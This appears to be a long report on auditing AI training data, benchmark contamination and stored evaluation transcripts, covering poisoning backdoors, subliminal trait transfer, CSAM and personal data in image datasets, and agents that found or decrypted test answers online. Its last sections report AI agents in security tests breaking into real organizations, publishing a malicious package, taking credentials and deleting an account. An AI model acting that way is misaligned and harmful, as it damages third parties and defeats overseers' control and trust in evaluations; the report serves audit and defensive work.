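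The extra environments probably reduced biased reasoning, since the two runs had so much else in common, but they may not have been the only difference. Anthropic had trained an earlier version of Mythos 5 with some of these environments, then dropped them for the released version, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It also began penalizing the model for asking unnecessary questions. If the comparison used the earlier version, that penalty could explain part of the gap, because a model that learns not to ask whether it is allowed to do something might well rationalize doing it.

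Anthropic now calls dropping the environments a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behavior. The comparison supports that, but it doesn't explain why the model was already reasoning this way at the starting point, where it scored worse than the released model.

### Testing a suspected cause

An investigator who suspects, from a search or an influence score, that certain training text caused an output can test this directly on a smaller model. For the blackmail claim, she could train one on a corpus with stories about evil AI removed and other text about AI left in. She would also need a comparison model trained on the same corpus with an equal amount of randomly chosen text removed instead, to check whether removing any text has the same effect. Training several models of each kind would show how much the results vary by chance. *Alignment Pretraining* trained only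 one model for each of its four main conditions.

Each of those models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end GPU. Training three models without the stories and three comparison models would take about 120,000 hours, or $360,000 at $3 an hour. That is a lot of money for a university but not for Anthropic. Even small tests can take a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours just to check its influence estimates by retraining.

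A result from a small model may not hold for a large one, and a small model may not be capable of blackmail at all. For causes that arise late in training, the investigator can avoid this problem by starting from a saved copy of the real model and repeating only the last part of training, with and without the suspect data. Anthropic could compare its two versions of Mythos 5 because it still had the copy from halfway through. A developer that wants to be able to do this has to keep such copies, the training environments and a record of the order of the training data.

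## What audits of training data find and miss

Most audits of training data check whether a dataset contains something it shouldn't, such as illegal images or people's private documents. This is simpler than finding out why a model behaves as it does, which can take several training runs. Outsiders have audited open datasets this way several times. The results usually show what a dataset contains, but it takes more evidence to show that a particular model was trained on it.

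### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2022, the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen were all trained on parts of it, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025).

Fortune (2023) reports that in September 2023 a researcher alerted David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory to suspicious keywords in the captions of a public dataset. Thiel then searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as he describes in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023).

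Thiel relied mainly on hashes, short fingerprints computed from files. Child protection organizations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so he could find matches without looking at the images. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single byte of the file changes, while Microsoft's PhotoDNA computes a looser fingerprint that also matches resized or slightly edited copies. To find images that weren't on any list, he used classifiers and looked for pictures similar to the known ones.

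404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that an audit of the dataset found 3,226 suspected cases of child sexual abuse material, and that outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them.

LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before the report came out. The complaint seems fair, since earlier notice would have shortened the time people could download the links.

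To clean the dataset, LAION (2024) used hashes from three sources:

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

In early 2023, LAION had saved a hash of every image to detect tampering, so it didn't have to open any links. Some images matched more than one list, so it removed 2,236 links in all. LAION calls this number an upper bound on the links to suspected material known to the two organizations, and says it refutes claims that there were many thousands.

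The table doesn't support so much confidence. The two organizations' lists produced at most 1,147 matches among the 2,236 removed links. At least 1,089 links, almost half, therefore matched only the hashes from Thiel, who had also searched this particular dataset by other means. Exact hashes also miss edited copies, and no list includes images that nobody has reported. But LAION is probably right that many of the removed links were already dead.

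Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on the old version. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing those models where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that the company Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Old copies of the dataset were also hard to recall because no central authority hosts the images, as the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains.

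The evidence linking this dataset to particular models is unusually strong because the developers had disclosed using it. But they used only parts of it, so the audit doesn't show which of the illegal images each model was trained on. According to Thiel's report, the images probably had some influence on the models, but a model can also combine what it has learned separately about children and about sex.

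Stanford scanned only LAION's dataset. Private datasets also collected from the web may well contain the same images, but outsiders could not check them. LAION, which had published its data, had to withdraw it, while companies that kept their data secret avoided the search. This gives developers little incentive to be open.

### Counting slurs

Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched their Elasticsearch index of FineWeb-2 for 53 German, 75 French and 24 Italian slurs and curse words from the Weaponized Word dictionary. Exact-phrase searches matched an average of 7,590 documents per German term, 7,607 per French term and 5,887 per Italian term.

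These counts are a poor measure of how much of the corpus is harmful. Elasticsearch normally stops counting at 10,000 hits. If that limit applied here, many terms probably reached it, and their true counts could be much higher. Many hits are also harmless. The top results for a rude German way of saying "shut up" included a joke encyclopedia, a translation page and a mug for sale. The team also searched an English dataset for "vaccines cause autism", and the top results included a page where this was posed as a question and answered "No".

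A random sample is better for measuring how common something is, because people can read the pages. Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1% of Common Crawl that found hate speech on 2% to 6% of pages and sexually explicit material on about 2%. They present their own search as a sample case study, and it showed that the tool works.

The search came closer to a model's real training data than the LAION audit did, because it covered text the Swiss project had already filtered for its own model. But the developers were still working on that model, so the search couldn't show what text it was finally trained on.

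### Personal documents in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues looked for personal data in DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion links and captions. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 0.1% of it. They used software to read text in images and flag names, card numbers and similar data, then checked the flagged items by eye because the software often misidentified random digits as account numbers.

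Audits of training data have found images of credit cards, passports, driver's licenses and birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption.

A keyword search for résumés returned 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. The team judged 805 of these to be legible and not obviously fake, and matched 168 to a real person's online profile or a news story. The sample was a thousandth of CommonPool, so the full dataset would contain about 168,000 such résumés, with a 95% confidence interval from 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because the keywords were mostly English and some people have no public profile.

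CommonPool's compilers used software to blur faces and protect people, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million faces. A developer's statement that it filters personal data is therefore of little use without a measurement of what the filter misses.

Sampling worked well here because personal data is so common. It would have been a poor way to find the images in LAION-5B, where a 0.1% sample would have contained about two of the 2,236 links.

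It is unclear whether any commercial model trained on CommonPool. The compilers meant it for research, but its license allows commercial use, and people have downloaded the DataComp datasets more than two million times. All the image links worked in 2023, but 21.4% of those in the sample failed in 2025, so a developer and an auditor who use the same list two years apart get different datasets. The paper mainly uses its findings to argue that privacy law shouldn't treat personal information as free to collect just because it is on the public web.

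### Looking up a song or a book

Alex Reisner, a reporter at *The Atlantic*, has made several training datasets searchable so that artists can look for their own work. Developments Today's *A public index puts AI music training data in plain view*, which draws on reporting by The Verge, describes four music datasets. One has about 12 million tracks, another about 9 million, and the other two more than 100,000 each. The artists listed include Radiohead and Lady Gaga.

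Three of the four datasets are lists of links to services such as YouTube and Spotify, so finding a song in one of them doesn't show that any developer downloaded the audio. Google and Stability AI have confirmed in research papers that they used these datasets. Some of their research models were therefore probably trained on the songs, but this doesn't show what went into their commercial products.

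In 2023, Reisner published a search page for Books3, a collection of more than 180,000 pirated books. Meta had disclosed in its paper on the first Llama model that Books3 was part of the training data, so a novelist who found her book there could be fairly sure that Llama had trained on it. For a model whose developer has disclosed nothing, the same result shows only that a pirated copy was available. If she doesn't find her book, the model could still have trained on a copy in a private dataset.

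### Poisoned documents

In all these audits, the searchers knew roughly what they were looking for. But someone who plants harmful training data will try to make it hard to recognize. They may want to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison. Leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for them, but the experiments gave no sign that size protects a model.

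If the documents in the largest corpus averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million of them. An auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250. She could run a classifier on every document, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, she would have about 260,000 false alarms to review.

An index is much more useful once someone has noticed the odd behavior and knows what triggers it. The auditor can then search for the trigger and within seconds find the documents containing it, if the developer still has the corpus.

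### Data with nothing to read

Training data can change a model in ways that nothing in the text reveals. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a student model, a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

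The same thing happened when the teacher was a model that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions. Students trained on a normal teacher's numbers did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same, or nearly the same, starting weights. The teacher is a slightly altered version of the model that the student starts from. When the student is trained to imitate the teacher's output, its weights move in a similar direction, even if the output has nothing to do with the trait. The researchers proved a version of this for a single, very small training step. The trait generally didn't pass between models from different families. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt,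 without training on them, didn't pass on the trait either.

Most synthetic text probably doesn't carry hidden traits from one company's model to another's. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on the output of closely related models, a common practice. An auditor can't find a hidden trait by searching the text, but she can ask which model wrote it, what weights that model started from and how it behaved. To audit GPT-6 Astra, she would need to know whether it shares starting weights with any of the three older models that wrote some of its synthetic data.

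### Proving which corpus was used

An auditor who searches a private corpus has to trust that the developer didn't clean it before the audit and that the model was trained on it. Publishing a fingerprint of the corpus before training would help guard against cleaning, but it wouldn't show what the model was trained on.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes the usual way to compute such a fingerprint, a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash is left, which it publishes. If it later changes any document, the recomputed hash won't match the published one. To prove that one document is in a corpus of 10 billion, it needs to supply only about 34 other hashes, since 2<sup>34</sup> is about 17 billion. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signing such hashes together with the finished model. This makes the developer's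 claim hard to alter later, but a developer could still sign a false claim.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out ways to check the training itself. The developer gives a trusted verifier the data in the order of use, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier can then do three things:

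- Retrain a short stretch from one checkpoint and see whether the result is close to the next one. It won't be identical, because hardware adds small random differences.
- Test what each checkpoint remembers. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on, and the advantage then fades. The verifier subtracts the model's loss on a document from its average loss on unseen text. If the developer is honest, the difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that document.
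- Check the order of the data. The developer has to derive both the starting weights and the order from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character would produce a completely different order, so it can't easily invent a false dataset afterwards that fits the real checkpoints.

The memory and ordering tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the training run if the verifier samples 1% of the data. For a $500 million run, that would be $6.5 million, plus the cost of any retraining. In experiments on a small GPT-2 model, the tests detected invented checkpoints. They also detected when the developer had left out as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used in a stretch of training.

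Audits are much weaker against secret additions, because the verifier can't test whether the model has memorized a document she doesn't know about. A large addition shows up as an unusual jump in the weights, and retraining that part of the run confirms it. Choi and colleagues say that a modest amount of extra data at a few points in training would go undetected, so their method can't yet detect backdoors or copyright violations. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because nobody can fix the data and their order in advance.

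Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to close the gap by recording every update to the model. Their software takes fingerprints of the data used and of the weights before and after each update, then signs them and adds them to a chain. It also repeats a random 1% of updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. If a developer secretly added text to 250 separate updates, the chance of catching at least one would be about 92% (1 − 0.99<sup>250</sup>). If the developer put all the text into one update, the chance would be 1%, and one update can easily hold an entire exam. The published tests spread the additions evenly through training, which favors the method.

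On a model with 2 billion parameters, the recording added up to 19% to the training time. The same percentage of a $500 million run would be $95 million. The overhead might be smaller for a frontier model, because Liu and Sharma found that it was lowest when training was spread over several processors. Their fast version relies on a scrambled program running on the developer's own machines, and assumes that the developer can't alter or imitate it.

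Another option is secure hardware, such as recent processors that can isolate a program from the machine's owner and sign a statement of what ran and on which data. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built on Intel and NVIDIA chips, with less than 11% overhead for common operations. The auditor has to trust the chipmakers, and the design doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware, which is a serious gap if the suspect is a developer with its own data center.

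A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so in principle a developer could use one to prove what it trained on without showing anyone the data. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) knew of no system that covered the whole process from raw data to finished model. Liu and Sharma consider such proofs usually too slow for training.

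Even a mathematically sound proof can fail if the developer sees the audit data too early, because it can then forge training data to pass. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier schemes for certifying models. Most either required trusting the developer's data or model, or left unspecified when the developer would see the audit data. The developer should therefore have to commit to its corpus and model before the auditor reveals what she will test.

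Most of these methods have to be in place before training begins. A developer that kept its checkpoints and the order of its data could still let a verifier test an old model for memorized data, but it couldn't sign each update after training had ended.

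## Whether corpus search can show that a test was contaminated

An examiner who searches a corpus for her test questions has to decide how much of a question must appear there to count as a match. She then has to estimate how much the matches raised the model's score.

### Cutting a test into pieces

Because an exact search misses even slightly altered copies, contamination checks cut each question into overlapping pieces and search for those. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, ran a check of this kind on 83 terabytes of indexed text:

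1. Cut out every stretch of 50 characters that begins at the start of a word.
2. Search the corpus for each stretch and note whether it occurs at all.
3. Calculate the share of stretches that occur. The question is "dirty" if the share is at least 80%, "suspicious" if it is between 20% and 80%, and clean if it is lower.

A 240-character question yields about 32 pieces. If the corpus contains a perfect copy, the program finds every piece. If the copy differs by one word in the middle, about nine pieces include that word and no longer match. The share of pieces found then falls to 72%, and the question's label changes from dirty to suspicious.

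The team's web page, *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, lists the percentage of dirty questions in many benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. The figures below come from two older collections and three monthly crawls:

| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | April 2025 crawl | May 2025 crawl | June 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 13.2 | 28.4 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
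| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| SWE-bench (repairing real software) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 74.2% for GSM8K is probably due to the crawler reaching a few pages that reproduce most of the test, since the test can't have become a hundred times more common on the web within a month. In a crawl from January 2025, most of the GSM8K matches came from a single Hugging Face dataset that reuses the questions with deliberate mistakes in the solutions.

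These rates describe raw crawls, not the data any particular model trained on. SWE-bench has a rate of zero in these crawls, but its tasks come from public code on GitHub, which AI developers also collect for training, and some models can reproduce the solutions from memory.

For reading tests, the check looks for the passage instead of the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so the 40.1% probably shows mainly that DCLM-baseline contains a lot of Wikipedia.

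It also matters whether the answer appears with the question. The team had GPT-4o-mini sort the dirty questions on this basis. In DCLM-baseline, about 85% appeared with the right answer and 11% without it. In the January 2025 crawl, the shares were 64% and 30%. A model can't have memorized the answer from a page that contains only the question, so an auditor should report the two rates separately.

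### Chance matches and missed copies

The question "Where do you buy vegetables?" appears in a common-sense test and also in an unrelated dialogue on the web, so a corpus search can wrongly flag it as contaminated. GPT-4o-mini classified 1% to 3% of the flagged ("dirty") questions as false matches like this one, typically because the question was very short.

Searching for longer runs of tokens produces fewer chance matches but misses more edited copies. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a filter that Ai2 wrote and the K2 team adapted. The filter normally looks for runs of five tokens shared by a test and a training document, but the team raised this to eight. When it finds a shared run, it extends the match one token at a time. It handles the question, the answer and any passage separately, so a document that copies only the question scores lower than one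 that copies everything. The team removed documents that scored 0.85 or more.

The paper found little contamination, but it warns that the filter can't find paraphrased or translated questions. It removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks whose results it reports, so the filtering would not protect an examiner using a different test.

Paraphrased test questions in training data can raise a model's scores a lot. The software blog tianpan.co (2026) describes an experiment in which a small Llama model matched GPT-4 on three well-known benchmarks after training on reworded versions of their questions. The reworded questions had passed the usual filters.

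Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for near-copies of test questions that had ended up in real training data. They used embeddings to search all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, then had a Gemini model judge the closest matches. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. For instance, MBPP, a test of short Python programs, asks for a function that turns lists within lists into one flat list, and the training data contained a function that does this but is written quite differently.

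The researchers found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Ai2 had already filtered this data. When they applied various developers' published filters to the pairs of problems and duplicates, the best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Anthropic's filter for Claude Opus 4.5 removed less than 1% of either.

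The 100% figure for MBPP should be read with some caution. In a check against human labels, the first Gemini judge accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. At that rate, checking 100 candidates per problem would produce at least one false match for nearly every problem (1 − 0.945<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.997). A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, so the result depends on how many of the first judge's errors it caught. The first judge also missed some real duplicates, including 30% of those in one category.

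A more basic objection is that text can help a model answer a test question without contaminating the test. Programming courses explain how to flatten a list, and a student who learned it there hasn't cheated. Such text counts as contamination only if it teaches the model to pass MBPP without teaching it to program.

### How much contamination raises a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a search finds 200 of them in the training data. The model answers 90% of those correctly and 60% of the rest, so it gets 180 + 480 = 660 right, or 66%. If it would have got 60% of the 200 right without seeing them, contamination added 60 right answers, or 6 points. But questions that circulate online may be easier than the others. If the model would have got 80% of them right anyway, contamination added only 2 points. In general:

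inflation = share of questions seen × (score on them − score on them without exposure)

Researchers can search the corpus to find what share of the test questions appeared in the training data, and they have the model's score from the test results. They can't observe what the model would have scored without seeing those questions, so they have to estimate it, usually by writing new questions of similar difficulty.

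tianpan.co reports that researchers who did this for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, found scores on the original inflated by up to 16 points.

Anthropic got a different result for CharXiv, a test on charts from scientific papers. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company reported searching its full pretraining data for questions with distinctive answers and finding most of the question-answer pairs there. It then rewrote 100 items, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview did better on the new versions than on the originals, as did Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to the score.

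That seems reasonable, but all three models did better on the rewritten items, which suggests that these were slightly easier. The difference in difficulty could hide a small effect of memorization. With only 100 items, a difference of a few points could also be due to chance.

Another weakness of comparisons with new questions is the assumption that contamination helps only with the questions the model saw. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this assumption by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark and measuring its score on both halves. MuSR is a benchmark of reasoning problems such as murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic is a benchmark of logic puzzles.

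| Benchmark | Training text | Gain on the half it trained on | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact or reworded copies | About 20 points | About 20 points |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 17 points | 9 points |
| MBPP | Reworded copies | 2 points | 7 points |

An auditor who compared scores on seen and unseen MuSR questions would find no gap and conclude that contamination had no effect, even though both scores had risen by 20 points.

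Scores on related tests mostly didn't improve, so the model seems to have learned something specific to each benchmark. However, the related test for MuSR was a poor way to detect improvement because it was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing. The training answers were step-by-step solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, so part of the gain may also come from imitating a stronger model. Training on text that resembled MuSR problems but didn't duplicate them barely changed the score.

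Scores on unseen MuSR problems still rose by 10 to 11 points at a more realistic dose of four duplicates in every 10,000 training examples. Even a very small proportion of duplicates could therefore matter if they were in the training data. But the researchers found no MuSR duplicates in the data they searched, so this doesn't mean that Olmo 3's published MuSR score was inflated by that much.

The effect may also grow with model size. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) compared models trained with different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. The same number of copies reduced loss on that test proportionally more in larger models. Experiments on small models may therefore understate the problem for the largest ones.

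### Checks on the model alone

Outsiders who can't search a corpus have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behavior. If a model assigns a surprisingly high probability to the exact wording of a question, the question may have been in its training data. But some sentences are predictable anyway, so the tester needs to compare the result with those for similar questions that can't have been in the training data.

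Another method uses the order of the test questions. A model that never trained on the test should be no more likely to favor the published order than a random one. The tester shuffles the questions 99 times and calculates the probability that the model assigns to each of the 100 versions, including the original. If the model never trained on the test, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the highest probability. The method works only if the questions have no natural order and the model trained on them in the published order. It also requires access to probabilities, which many closed models don't provide.

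Neither test is likely to detect paraphrases, because both depend on exact wording. According to tianpan.co, research in 2025 also found that further training on clean data can conceal contamination from an earlier stage. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

Reciting a solution is much stronger evidence of exposure. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment on 500 tasks from SWE-bench. GPT-5, which had the solutions, questioned three models for up to 15 turns per task, trying to get them to reveal details they could know only from training. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced details of the task and the exact change to the code.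 GPT-5.2 also reproduced a fix.

The experiment shows that all three models had trained on some of the material, but not that they had trained on the benchmark. They could have learned the fixes from the software's public history. The experiment also can't rule out that a model trained on material it doesn't recite.

Anthropic used a simpler check for BrowseComp, which tests agents on finding obscure facts on the web. It ran Mythos Preview without web access or extended reasoning, and the model still answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. In some cases, the model wrote long answers and worked out the solution from what it knew. Among short answers, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorization.

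### Answers found online during the test

An agent with web access can look up the answers during a test, even if none of them were in its training data. Han, Mankikar and colleagues called this search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). Reviewers can detect it by reading a transcript of the test, but not by searching the training corpus.

In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards and testing, searched transcripts of its earlier evaluations for cases where models had found answers during the test. On 40 hacking challenges, it found that GPT-5 got the answer from a write-up on the web in three runs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in one. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the software that already contained the bug fix. CAISI had collected these transcripts for other purposes, and without them it would have had only the scores.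 It warns that its search tool may have missed other cases.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents found the answers to medical test questions while searching. Their main agent, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, found the answers to 24% of the questions on MedMCQA, an older test taken from Indian medical entrance exams. The figure was 8% on a medical part of MMLU and about 3% or less on four other tests.

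By one estimate, contamination inflated results by up to 4% on a set of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This estimate seems too high. The agent scored 24.8% on the whole set and 20.8% on the questions for which its searches returned no link to sites likely to host test material, a gap of 4 points. But its searches found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, and finding those answers can account for at most 2 points.

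The effect on MedMCQA may be larger. The agent got about 95% of the questions right when it had found the answer and 85% when it hadn't. If the two groups were equally hard, the formula gives 0.24 × 10, or about 2.4 points of inflation. Without web search, the agent scored 72% on the whole test. If it would have scored the same on the leaked questions without finding the answers, the inflation was more than 5 points.

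A model can find many of a test's answers online without scoring much higher. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. The 60% is still a good reason to distrust the test as a measure of research skill.

Developers try to stop models from finding test answers online by blocking websites, with mixed success. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked known sources, had a model review every transcript and marked confirmed cases as wrong. But The Decoder reports that on BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test it was taking, found the password in public source code and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

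The system card for Opus 4.6 shows how unintended solutions affect a score. After improving its transcript search, Anthropic found three more in its best single-agent run, marked them wrong, and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent version, it found 11 more, blocked the leaks, and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct. Rerunning a question is fairer than marking it wrong, but evaluators need transcripts to identify which questions to rerun.

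### Disputes that a search could settle

Spiesberger and colleagues also found that at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, on which Ai2 reports scores, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Ai2 has since corrected this. Ai2's own filter had missed the overlap, but outsiders could confirm it because the data was public.

Among developers with closed corpora, Anthropic was unusually open about the embarrassing result of its CharXiv search. It also disclosed that its training data contained many images from MMMU-Pro, a test based on university-level material. It left out the MMMU-Pro score because it couldn't write enough equally difficult replacements to measure how the images had affected it.

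The dispute over SWE-bench Verified was harder to resolve. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make rivals look better. OpenAI's evidence came from what models reproduced from memory. Its post doesn't mention a search of its own training data, which could have shown how many of the 500 fixes were in that data.

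OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that o3 often failed. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). For example, one task required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI called such tasks "extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model". If no model could solve them honestly, the highest score a model could honestly reach would be 83.6%.

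In April, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview. To reach that score, the model must have solved at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks on average. It may have guessed some of the missing details from the style of the surrounding code or memorized them in training.

Anthropic had a model compare each solution with the official one and estimate the probability of memorization. At its reference setting, this filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview also improved on private tests. This is good evidence that memorization doesn't explain most of the improvement, but weaker evidence that it didn't raise the 93.9% score. A model that has memorized only a required function name can write the rest of the code itself, and the result won't look copied.

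A corpus search could show which of the 82 fixes were in the training data. If Mythos Preview solved the faulty tasks much more often when the fix was in the data, it probably relied on memory. If nearly all the fixes were there, which is likely for such popular software, the comparison wouldn't work, and Anthropic would need to test the model on bugs fixed after its training data ends.

Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* raises a similar concern about memorization on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. In September, Anthropic still reported SWE-bench Pro for Fable 5.1 but dropped SWE-bench Verified, and the new card has no separate section on contamination.

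## Whether retained logs reveal incidents that other signals miss

CAISI could look for cheating in its old tests because it still had the transcripts. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, searched transcripts for more serious incidents, in which AI agents had attacked or tried to attack real organizations during security tests.

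The agents were working on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The cases differ in who noticed the incident first and how long that took, so they give some idea of what stored transcripts add to other warning signs.

### Break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed

Anthropic started looking for incidents only because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found three incidents by July 24. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Six of those runs involved break-ins, four of them at the same company.

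The test prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew it was open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application after its own target had gone offline.

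When Anthropic published its report, it had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had detected anything. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but Anthropic learned of the upload only when it searched its transcripts. That was probably at least six weeks later, since the run was part of testing before the model's release on June 9.

The transcripts had been available throughout. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling is a poor way to find six runs among 141,006. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. A 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one, but only about a 1 in 300 chance of catching all three incidents.

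A developer also needs to keep its transcripts so that it can correct or complete its first report. In its July report, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data. After going back to the same records, it added in September that the model had deleted a user's account in one of the runs.

### The fourth break-in

While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in that the first search had missed. The break-in happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

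The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, making the exercise impossible to solve. It tried to end the task, but the command failed because of another setup error. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. In between, it broke into a third party's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

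The first search missed this run because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the runs with possible internet access, and the agent overlooked a whole set of them. This run was not among the 141,006 transcripts, so reading those more carefully wouldn't have found it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of reinforcement learning, tests unrelated to security, and the logs of subagents (helpers that a model starts for part of a task). The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9% of the total, for Claude to review. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

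Finding all four incidents is some reassurance, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.24). Anthropic already knew about the four when it ran the search. The first stage would also discard any transcript in which an agent did damage without leaving a sign of internet access, for example inside the company's own network.

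Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes less serious cases found later, in which Claude ran commands on other people's servers, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It said the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

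### What a 30-day limit would have erased

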